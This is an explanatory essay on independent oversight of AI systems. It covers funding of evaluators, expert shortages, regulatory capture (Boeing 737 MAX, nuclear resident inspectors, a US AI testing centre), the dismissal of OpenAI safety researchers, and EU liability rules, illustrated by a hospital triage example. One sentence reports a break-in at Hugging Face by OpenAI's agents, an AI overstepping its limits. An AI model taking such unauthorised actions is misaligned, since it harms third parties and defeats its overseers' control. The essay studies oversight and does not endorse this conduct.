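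AI evaluators are more likely to accept a narrow question or leave out an awkward detail than to invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, and there is no evidence that they have invented any. A central fund would reduce the pressure to please a company, but someone would still have to make sure they could ask the right questions.

### Four ways to pay for an overseer

Having the company pay the overseer is the simplest option and the easiest to start without a law. The contract can fix the fee in advance and forbid bonuses for good results. FAR.AI caps the share of its yearly revenue that comes from for-profit AI developers at 10%. Under that cap, an evaluator with $10 million in yearly revenue would lose at most $1 million if it upset all of these developers and they stopped paying. But the other 90% must come from other funders, so company payments under such a cap cannot support the whole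 profession.

When a company pays its overseer, any other business between them is a further danger to independence. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it. The letter's ban on other significant business and Article 31's restriction on consultancy both address this danger.

Several companies can pay into a common fund, which chooses and pays the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Placing a team the size of Apollo's in each of six companies would take 36 specialists. If each company paid $10 million, the fund could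 spend more than $1.6 million per specialist.

A formula based on capital spending would need adjusting for developers that rent computing power instead of building data centres. More seriously, a voluntary fund would still be vulnerable to pressure from its largest contributors. If one of six equal contributors left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, and its managers would know this when they chose the next assessor. Companies could reduce this risk by committing money irrevocably for several years, as Yoshino and Lemos propose for their standing body.

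A public levy would make contributions compulsory. The United States used this method after Enron's collapse, when it created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies and funded it through mandatory fees. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors. Even with a levy, the government could interfere by cutting the overseer's budget or going easy on a developer it regarded as a national champion. A law could reduce this risk by setting the levy's rate for several years and sending the money straight to the overseer.

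Philanthropy lets an evaluator operate without money from AI companies. METR relies mainly on donations, with a small income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although it accepts free use of their models. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support everyone needed. Donors also have their own opinions and may lose interest in routine inspections once the subject is no longer new.

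A levy is probably the best long-term choice for the most capable models, because it removes the company's control over the amount and the recipient. The Gujarat trial supports this only in part, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. The trial therefore did not test what happens when regulated companies fund the pool and lobby over how to run it. Until a levy exists, a common fund with multi-year commitments would be better than separate contracts.

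A hospital and its software provider could pay a fixed fee into an account held by the market surveillance authority, which would choose the custodian from an approved list. A national levy would be excessive for one hospital.

### The shortage of experts

Strict independence may be impractical because few people can assess the most capable models, and many of them have worked for or with the companies that build them. The American government warned in NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI. METR has to compete with the leading AI companies for staff, as its founder explained in a forum post as elizabethbarnes. Thurnherr and colleagues add that private companies hold much of the expertise and data needed to design evaluations.

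An unqualified overseer can be worse than a conflicted one. Someone who has never trained a large model may not know how to bring out its dangerous abilities and may honestly report that it has none, leaving the public less safe but more confident. A lifetime ban on former employees would keep Christiano off OpenAI's safety committee, even though he would probably be harder to fool than most people eligible to serve.

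Overseers can be independent even if they once worked in the industry. Suppose that 100 people can do this work and that 60 of them once worked for one of the six companies in the White House accord, ten at each. Banning all former employees would leave 40 people, while barring them only from assessing their former employer would leave 90 for each company. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, so even that restriction could end after a few years.

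Owning shares in an AI developer is a harder problem for an overseer's independence than having worked there. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time. A former employee with $2 million in one developer's shares has a reason to judge that developer leniently and its rivals harshly. Disclosing the shares would not remove the conflict, so such a person should not assess the developer or its rivals. Article 31 already requires notified bodies to be independent of both a provider and its competitors.

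The Gujarat result is also encouraging here, because the same audit firms became more truthful when the terms of their work changed. Regulators who cannot find enough people without ties to the industry can still change who chooses the overseers, who pays them and who checks their work. The shortage is much less severe for ordinary high-risk systems. The hospital's custodian, for example, needs a statistician, someone who understands clinical software, and experienced triage nurses from another hospital. None of them needs to have worked for the provider.

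## How do overseers come to side with those they oversee?

Overseers can come to side with a company without taking a bribe or breaking a rule. Capture usually happens gradually, as an overseer gives the company the benefit of the doubt a little more often over several years. Each decision seems reasonable at the time. Capture differs from incompetence, where the overseer cannot find the faults, and from deception, where the company hides them. The three problems look much the same from outside but need different remedies.

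### Four routes to capture

Suppose it is 2031, and the hospital's custodian has found nothing serious since the faulty update of 2028. The custodian's term ends next year, and the software provider is hiring. An overseer who hopes for a job or another contract has a reason to be agreeable now. Even a nonprofit that takes no fees can feel this pressure. METR is one, and it admitted that it worded parts of its OpenAI report with future invitations in mind.

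Research suggests that the hope of a future job can make overseers either more lenient or tougher. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that this leniency lowered the quality of the patents. But when Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, they found that those who later joined law firms that defend companies had, on the whole, pursued cases more aggressively. An ambitious lawyer may impress a future employer by being tough. An AI evaluator might impress one by finding a fault that nobody else could, or might decide that a friendly report is safer.

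The second route is reliance on the provider for information. Suppose a custodian can see every update but asks the same two engineers at the provider to explain them. After three years, the custodian's idea of a normal update comes largely from those engineers. It may stop asking certain questions because the engineers have always had good answers, and so fail to ask when they don't have one.

Long contact can also produce a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture". The custodian has seen the hospital's staff work hard through two winters and no longer thinks of them as people who might cut corners. This is hard to distinguish from learning, because someone who knows a hospital well should worry less about some things.

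Finally, an overseer may fear reprisal, such as a lawsuit, a lost contract or a campaign to discredit them. Reprisals can also target the people an overseer relies on for information. If a nurse loses her job after speaking frankly to the custodian, other nurses will say less.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate part of its certification work to manufacturers. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 employees, called authorised representatives, checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. This makes sense because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than a regulator could. But Boeing paid these representatives and decided on their promotions.

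The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. In the first crash, it activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it.

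*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames Boeing's engineering and secrecy as well as "regulatory capture" at the FAA. The report followed an 18-month investigation in which the staff received about 600,000 pages of records. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), two of the five main factors the report identifies concern oversight: the authorised representatives' divided loyalties and Boeing's influence over how the FAA supervised it.

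When Boeing surveyed the representatives in November 2016, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. These perceptions do not show that any representative approved a dangerous design. But a system that depends on people speaking up is unreliable if more than a quarter of them are afraid to.

Some representatives did raise concerns, but only inside Boeing. The committee found that one did so in 2016 without telling the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design adequately, according to Business Jet Traveler. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on these employees, the first in June 2019, after both crashes (Claims Journal, 2020).

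The committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Those experts were government employees with secure jobs and salaries, but their independence made little difference once their managers sided with the company.

### Was it capture?

Like the committee, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. Its report, in October 2019, also found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough. But in January 2020 another committee, appointed by the US transportation secretary, judged the certification system effective and supported continued delegation.

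Sceptics complain that people often call a regulator captured merely because they dislike its decisions. In a 2013 book he edited with David Moss, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposes a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy shifted from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and worked for that result.

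The case of the overruled experts comes close to passing this test, because experts made a technical judgement, the decision went against it, and the company applied pressure. The case of MCAS itself is less clear. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud in 2022. An official who approves something based on false information has not necessarily sided with the company, although one who depended less on Boeing might have discovered the truth.

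The House committee argues that the regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed because an aircraft that complied with the rules crashed twice. That may be right, but weak rules, too few engineers or misleading information could each have led to the crashes without any overseer siding with Boeing. The remedies are better standards, a larger budget and a right to raw data, none of which would help with a manager who wants to please Boeing.

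Congress tried to address several of these causes in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law kept delegation but made the following changes:

- The FAA must approve each new authorised representative individually.
- A manufacturer's managers may not interfere with representatives' work for the FAA.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.
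- For two years, former FAA certification staff may not represent a manufacturer they oversaw in its dealings with the agency.
- Manufacturers' employees gained legal protection when they report safety problems.

The law also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its representatives had given managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but that they could still do so, particularly through pay and furlough decisions. A ban on interference is hard to enforce when an employer can give someone a disappointing raise without explaining why. Foitzik's in-house custodian would be vulnerable to the same kind of retaliation.

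### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces a similar problem but tries to limit it differently, through its inspectors' terms of employment. The NRC usually keeps at least two inspectors at each nuclear power site. They work there full-time and live within commuting distance, and such long contact can lead them to share the plant staff's outlook.

| | Boeing's authorised representatives, before the 2020 law | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
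|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | The NRC |
| Who decides on pay and promotion | Boeing's managers | The NRC's managers |
| Access | That of a Boeing employee | Immediate and equivalent to a regular plant employee's; staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming |
| Time with one company | No limit | Traditionally up to seven years at one site |
| Shares in the company | Allowed | Forbidden for inspectors, their spouses and their minor children |

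Nuclear plants pay for inspections through compulsory fees to the NRC, but a plant cannot choose its inspectors or reduce their salaries. The rule giving inspectors access closely resembles what evaluators have asked AI companies for, but it is part of federal regulations and does not depend on an invitation.

These arrangements did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that years of leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. Inspectors at the site knew of some signs, such as boric acid clogging air filters, but did not recognise their significance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC should have found or prevented the damage.

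A few months earlier, NRC staff had drafted an order that would have shut the plant by the end of 2001 to check for possible cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February. Its inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. As at the FAA, the clearest evidence of favour towards the company concerned people at headquarters, who were not covered by any rule on length of posting. A law could fail in the same way if it rotated the evaluators embedded in an AI company but let the same official decide for 15 years what to do with their warnings.

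### When the overseer serves a politician

A government overseer can lose its independence to its own superiors even if it resists pressure from companies. Critics fear this is happening at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It also says that the centre has no permanent leader. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

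A similar account had appeared in October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the administration decides AI policy.

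That reason is plausible, because the centre's results are of little use unless someone who can act on them reads them. Some people told the Associated Press that a closer connection could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, but mentioned the president's new AI task force and a report he has commissioned on risks.

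The critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. A politically controlled tester could also be unfairly harsh to a company that the president dislikes. Neither news report contains evidence that anyone has changed a finding. The centre was never strictly independent of the president, because the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will.

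The centre has also stopped publishing its research, which is more worrying. Congress was asking about this in August, before the new reporting line was reported, so the new reporting line alone cannot explain it. But Reuters reports that the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before October, so White House influence may be older than the informal arrangement. If the centre still published its tests, outsiders could compare results from before and after the change. Without published tests, even an honest centre cannot show that it has resisted pressure.

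### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni raises the question of reprisal against people who help an overseer. Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. According to the summary in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), OpenAI dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

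OpenAI has defended the dismissals without giving details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

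Korbak does make that connection. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two other bodies, Korbak and colleagues add that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

The other two cases seem to involve different conduct. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other organisations on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he did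 this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

Outsiders cannot tell which side is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the same sensitive information, and no company could let employees decide which secrets to pass on. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the company dismissed someone for talking to an investigator it had invited. A member of the safety committee could settle much of this by reading the investigation file and stating whether written rules existed at the time and whether OpenAI had applied them equally to others.

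The dismissals did not influence METR's report on the incident, which came out in late August. The three had feared that OpenAI might end its work with METR and give outside evaluators narrower access. OpenAI kept working with METR and announced a new agreement in November. The November terms restrict which employees Apollo's evaluators may speak to freely, although OpenAI might have wanted that restriction anyway. Even so, an engineer who now gets a question from an evaluator has to consider what happened to Korbak, without knowing exactly what he did wrong.

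The case is also some evidence against the usual suspicion that people who move between overseers and companies will side with the companies. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Both left these organisations, which test AI companies, to join one of the companies, and then publicly criticised their employer.

### Rotation

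Rotation means that an overseer must leave after a fixed period and someone with no history at the company takes over. There is fairly good evidence that a new inspector makes a difference. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Jungmin Lee found that in Florida, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported about 13% to 18% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. Part of that gap could reflect restaurants fixing what the first visit found, or newcomers recording trivial faults. The result may also not apply to AI systems, which are much harder to inspect than kitchens.

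Rotating overseers loses knowledge, because each new one has to learn how the system works and whom to ask. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a custodian finds 50% of faults in the first year and 80% in the second, after which familiarity lowers the share by either five or ten percentage points a year.

| Length of term | Average share found, losing 5 points a year | Average share found, losing 10 points a year |
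|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 65% | 65% |
| 4 years | 69% | 65% |
| 7 years | 65% | 54% |

One-year terms are the worst in either case, because the custodian is always a beginner. Seven years is worse than four in both cases, but only slightly if familiarity dulls attention slowly. Nobody has measured how quickly this happens in AI oversight, so the NRC's traditional limit rests more on argument than on evidence. An overlap of a few months between custodians would save some knowledge, but the outgoing custodian would also pass on their assumptions. It would be better for the newcomer to review a sample of old cases alone before hearing the predecessor's opinion of them.

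### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars an overseer from working for the company for some time after leaving the oversight role. The patent examiners' behaviour supports such a rule and the financial lawyers' behaviour does not, so its value probably depends on the kind of work. Examiners can please a future employer by approving its applications. An overseer who mainly approves updates is in the same position, while one known for finding faults is more like the lawyers.

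The 2020 aviation law bars former officials from representing the manufacturer before the FAA for two years, but does not stop them from taking other jobs with the manufacturer. An AI rule could do the same, and would deter fewer recruits than a complete ban. If a ban made an overseer give up a $500,000 salary for two years, the public would have to pay a large part of that sum or accept less qualified people. The rule should also cover senior officials who decide what to do with a report, because they can do a company larger favours than an inspector can.

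### Several overseers

Having several overseers helps only if they are not all lenient for the same reason. If each of four evaluators had a 20% chance of being too lenient, and their errors were unrelated, all four would be too lenient only 0.16% of the time. Their errors will be related if the same company chooses all four or if they all hope to work there. If they always erred together, the chance that all four were too lenient would be 20%, the same as for a single evaluator.

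Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because both examined the same banks, the researchers could distinguish lenient supervision from healthy banks. They found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for industry jobs, which is the usual explanation of capture. The leniency had more to do with concern for the local economy and, to some extent, with fewer resources, so a remedy based on the usual explanation would have been the wrong one.

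Two AI evaluators could take turns examining the same developer, with neither choosing the date. For government testers, a second body that answers to a different government would make political pressure easier to detect, because a change of president in the first country should not affect the second body's results.

### Publication

The case for publishing overseers' reports rests mainly on argument. A published report lets rivals, journalists and other evaluators notice that an overseer has become more lenient, and gives the overseer a reputation to protect. But a captured overseer can publish regularly and still leave out whatever matters. Publication works best when readers can compare the report with another source, such as a second overseer's report or a later record of accidents.

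Fixed publication dates would help more than letting overseers choose when to publish. If the hospital's custodian had to release the error figures by the tenth of each month, a missed release would be a warning. CAISSI had no such deadline, so its silence attracted attention only after some months.

The custodian could also publish a list of every concern raised with the hospital, with its date and outcome but without patients' details. If the custodian dropped a long run of concerns after a meeting with managers, readers could ask why, though there might be an innocent explanation.

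### Protection for people who report concerns

Employees often know about a problem first, so protecting them helps even an overseer who depends on the company for everything else. But the right to complain is not enough if the complaint goes to the person responsible for meeting the production schedule, as it did at Boeing. In June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager on the 737 assembly line, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were bypassing procedures, and recommended halting production temporarily. According to the House report, he waited more than five weeks for a meeting, and production continued to increase. Pierson knew nothing of MCAS, and his warnings concerned the factory, so a halt might not have prevented either crash.

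Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that rewarding whistleblowers may matter as well as protecting them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% in other industries. In health care, people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered. The industries also differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

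Rewards for whistleblowers would be harder to design for AI safety, because there is often no stolen money to share, and large payments might encourage weak or premature accusations. Protection is easier to provide, but it has to cover reports to the people employees actually talk to. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators, so an employee who confides in one would have to rely on other laws or on terms the evaluator negotiated with the company.

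## Who is liable when a supervised system does harm?

When a supervised AI system injures someone in the EU, the provider will usually be the easiest party to sue, because the injured person need not prove it was careless. A claim against the hospital or the custodian would normally depend on carelessness, and it is unsettled whether a custodian would owe patients a legal duty.

Suppose the patient with sepsis in the hospital example visited on 24 May 2028, spoke to staff through an interpreter, and suffered an injury worth €1 million in compensation. By then the faulty update had been running for more than five weeks, and the custodian had told the nurses about three weeks earlier to double-check low rankings for such patients.

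| Defendant | Basis of the claim | What the patient must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Strict liability for a defective product | A defect, an injury, and a link between them | The software was safe enough, or nobody could have discovered the fault |
| Hospital | Carelessness, under national law | That staff or managers did less than they reasonably should have, and that this caused the injury | It followed the provider's instructions and the custodian's advice |
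| Custodian | Carelessness, if a court accepts that it owed patients a duty | The duty, the carelessness and the link to the injury | It worked for the hospital and did not run the software |

In some countries the patient might not need to sue. Sweden's patient insurance, for example, pays for many avoidable injuries without anyone proving fault.

### The case against the provider

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces EU rules from 1985. It counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If the provider is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the provider's authorised representative.

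A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The existence of a better product is not enough to make another one defective, so the provider might argue that the update was only less good than the previous version. But for patients with interpreters, the update was also worse than no software, because it ranked 15% of them too low, while nurses working alone would have ranked only 10% too low.

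The patient could also cite the EU Court of Justice's 2015 *Boston Scientific* ruling. According to Chambers, the court held that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could be defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. Courts may not extend this reasoning to software, but it suits a fault that appears only in monthly totals.

The link between the defect and the injury is harder to prove. The old version ranked 8% of patients with interpreters too low, so it would have made the same mistake with about eight of every 15 such patients whom the update ranked too low. On those figures alone, the chance that the update caused this patient's low ranking is 7 in 15, or 47%, just short of "more likely than not". The custodian's archive solves this problem because the hospital can run the old version on the patient's record and show that it would have ranked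 the patient higher. The patient must then show that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm, which is a question for doctors.

The directive also makes proof easier in several ways. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court then presumes some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

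- **A defect,** if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- **A causal link,** if the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- **Either or both,** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

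The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. A provider that broke a relevant AI Act requirement for high-risk systems could start the case with a presumption against it.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or from its failure to supply an update that safety required. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That argument would be weak here, because a test with a few hundred interpreter cases would very probably have revealed the fault.

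The provider cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the nurse or the custodian, and no contract can limit that liability. But the directive largely preserves national rules on recovering money from other parties, so the provider might pay the patient and then sue the custodian for a share. A custodian's contract should settle this in advance.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

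EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. A summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

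The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies. In a country without an implementing law, the patient could ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or sue the state for the loss its delay caused. National laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, and that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption about technical complexity.

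None of these presumptions helps a patient who sues the hospital as the software's user. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. According to Bauer, the Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025.

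The withdrawal is still in dispute. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on reluctance among national governments and pointed to the AI Act and the new product rules. In an interview published a few days before Síkela spoke, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, argued that fines under the Act may punish a company without compensating its victims. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, thinks the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

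Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*) that several members of Parliament see gaps in the law when large companies run experiments that hurt people or European businesses. Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the new product rules for the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because those rules allow only natural persons to claim. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Stanciuc says Altman has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

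### What counts as careless

To win against the hospital or the custodian, the patient must show that they failed to take a reasonable precaution. American courts often explain this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is reasonable if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

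If a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P is the reduction in the probability of harm. Suppose a €60,000 safeguard would cut the chance of a €5 million loss by two percentage points. The safeguard is worth 0.02 × €5 million = €100,000, which is more than it costs, so omitting it is careless. European courts seldom write out the formula, but they weigh similar considerations.

The custodian approved the April update after a test with only 30 interpreter cases. Adding 300 more would have taken nurses 15 hours and cost €900 at €60 an hour. The larger test would have reduced expected harm by about €33,000 (0.05 × 0.66 × €1 million), assuming that one update in twenty has a fault of this kind, that each such fault leads to one €1 million injury, and that the larger test raises the chance of catching the fault from 29% to 95%.

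That comparison is unfair to the custodian if nobody could have predicted which patients the fault would affect. To protect twenty groups equally well, the custodian would have needed 6,000 extra cases, costing €18,000. If one update in twenty harms some group, the larger test is still worth €33,000, but the case against the custodian is much less clear-cut. In this example, the custodian had already chosen to sample patients with interpreters separately every month, so it can hardly claim it had no reason to think of them.

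The decision not to stop the software in early May is easier to defend. Stopping it would have harmed more patients than it helped, and those injuries count as part of the burden of stopping it. Having nurses rank only the patients who had interpreters would have been cheaper and safer. The patient's lawyer would ask why neither the custodian nor the hospital had ordered that.

The hospital would probably also have to explain what happened that night. If the nurses received the warning but had no time to act on it, the managers may have been careless even though the nurses were not. Hiring a custodian would not excuse the managers, because the AI Act requires the hospital to monitor the system.

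Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula does not work for some AI. If a hospital buys a system because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, the doctor cannot verify its answer, and B becomes practically infinite. Courts may then infer carelessness from the accident itself. This is a good objection to expecting a clinician to check every answer, but it applies less to a custodian, who can count mistakes across hundreds of patients without understanding how the system reached each answer.

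Htin would replace the vague standard with specific duties. Deployers would have to design the human supervisor's job so that a person could do it, and train staff on how the system fails. Developers would have to show they followed a recognised risk-management standard. Both would monitor the system after release and report failures. A court could check most of these duties from documents, although a company with excellent documents can still have poor oversight.

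### The keeper of a dangerous thing

French lawyers would also consider a much older rule in Article 1242 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for damage done by things in their keeping, even if they took every care. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. France's highest civil court settled this definition in 1941 in the *Franck* case, after a doctor's stolen car killed a man. The doctor still owned the car but was no longer its keeper, because the thief had taken over its use, direction and control.

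By this test, the hospital is the most likely keeper of the triage software. An outside custodian neither uses the software to treat patients nor directs its daily operation. The right to order a 72-hour pause gives it only narrow control. If that power alone made the custodian the keeper, the custodian would have to pay for every injury the software caused, including those from faults it had warned about.

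The provider might be a keeper too. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, the same French court distinguished control over a thing's use from control over its internal structure, which may stay with the manufacturer. The distinction suits software that a hospital uses but cannot open or repair. But French courts have applied it sparingly, and it has always been hard to tell which kind of control failed.

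Under the similar UAE rule that Abdou examines, the courts have treated someone as a thing's keeper only if they use, direct and control it for their own benefit. Abdou sees two obstacles to applying this rule to AI: lawyers have traditionally understood a "thing" as a physical object, and nobody fully controls an autonomous system. Abdou proposes "legal custody", which replaces physical control with a legal duty to keep the thing from harming others.

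Courts would have to apply that idea carefully, because a duty to keep a system from harming others is close to an outside custodian's job, and a broad reading could make the custodian strictly liable. Abdou intends the rule for operators, and it rests on the principle that whoever benefits from a thing should bear its burdens. A custodian on a flat fee gains nothing when the hospital treats more patients, which is a sound reason to exempt it from the rule.

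The rule might not help the sepsis patient much anyway. Abdou would let an operator avoid liability by proving an external cause, such as a programming error. The hospital could then blame the update, and the patient would have to pursue the provider. Abdou therefore also proposes a register that identifies each system's operator, compulsory insurance, and a guarantee fund, paid for by operators, for injuries that neither liability nor insurance covers.

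### Auditors, inspectors and a certifier of breast implants

Courts have generally protected auditors from claims by third parties. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold auditors liable for ordinary carelessness to a lender that had relied on the audited accounts of an insolvent rubber importer, though it left them open to claims of fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who relied on its accounts in a takeover, because the audit was meant to help shareholders supervise the company, not to guide people buying shares.

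A custodian cannot rely much on these cases, because they concerned financial loss and courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), England's Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. The hospital's patients are also a fairly definite group, and the custodian exists to keep them safe.

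A closer precedent is the scandal over breast implants from the French company PIP, which secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system as its notified body. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. TÜV had visited the factory eight times in ten years, always by appointment, and had never examined the implants or the company's business records.

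In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But once they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court recognised that certification was meant to protect patients, and held that when a careless certifier must compensate them depends on national law.

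National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, claimants argued that PIP's records would have shown that it was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2018 the Court of Cassation overturned a ruling in TÜV's favour, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent.

A custodian in the position of TÜV would have been safe from liability until the April results arrived in early May. Those results could have been due to chance, but they were a warning, so a court would have to decide whether questioning the provider and alerting the nurses was enough. A custodian's contract may also require more than the law required of TÜV. This custodian was responsible for checking results regularly from the first day.

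### Strict for what it holds, fault-based for what it watches

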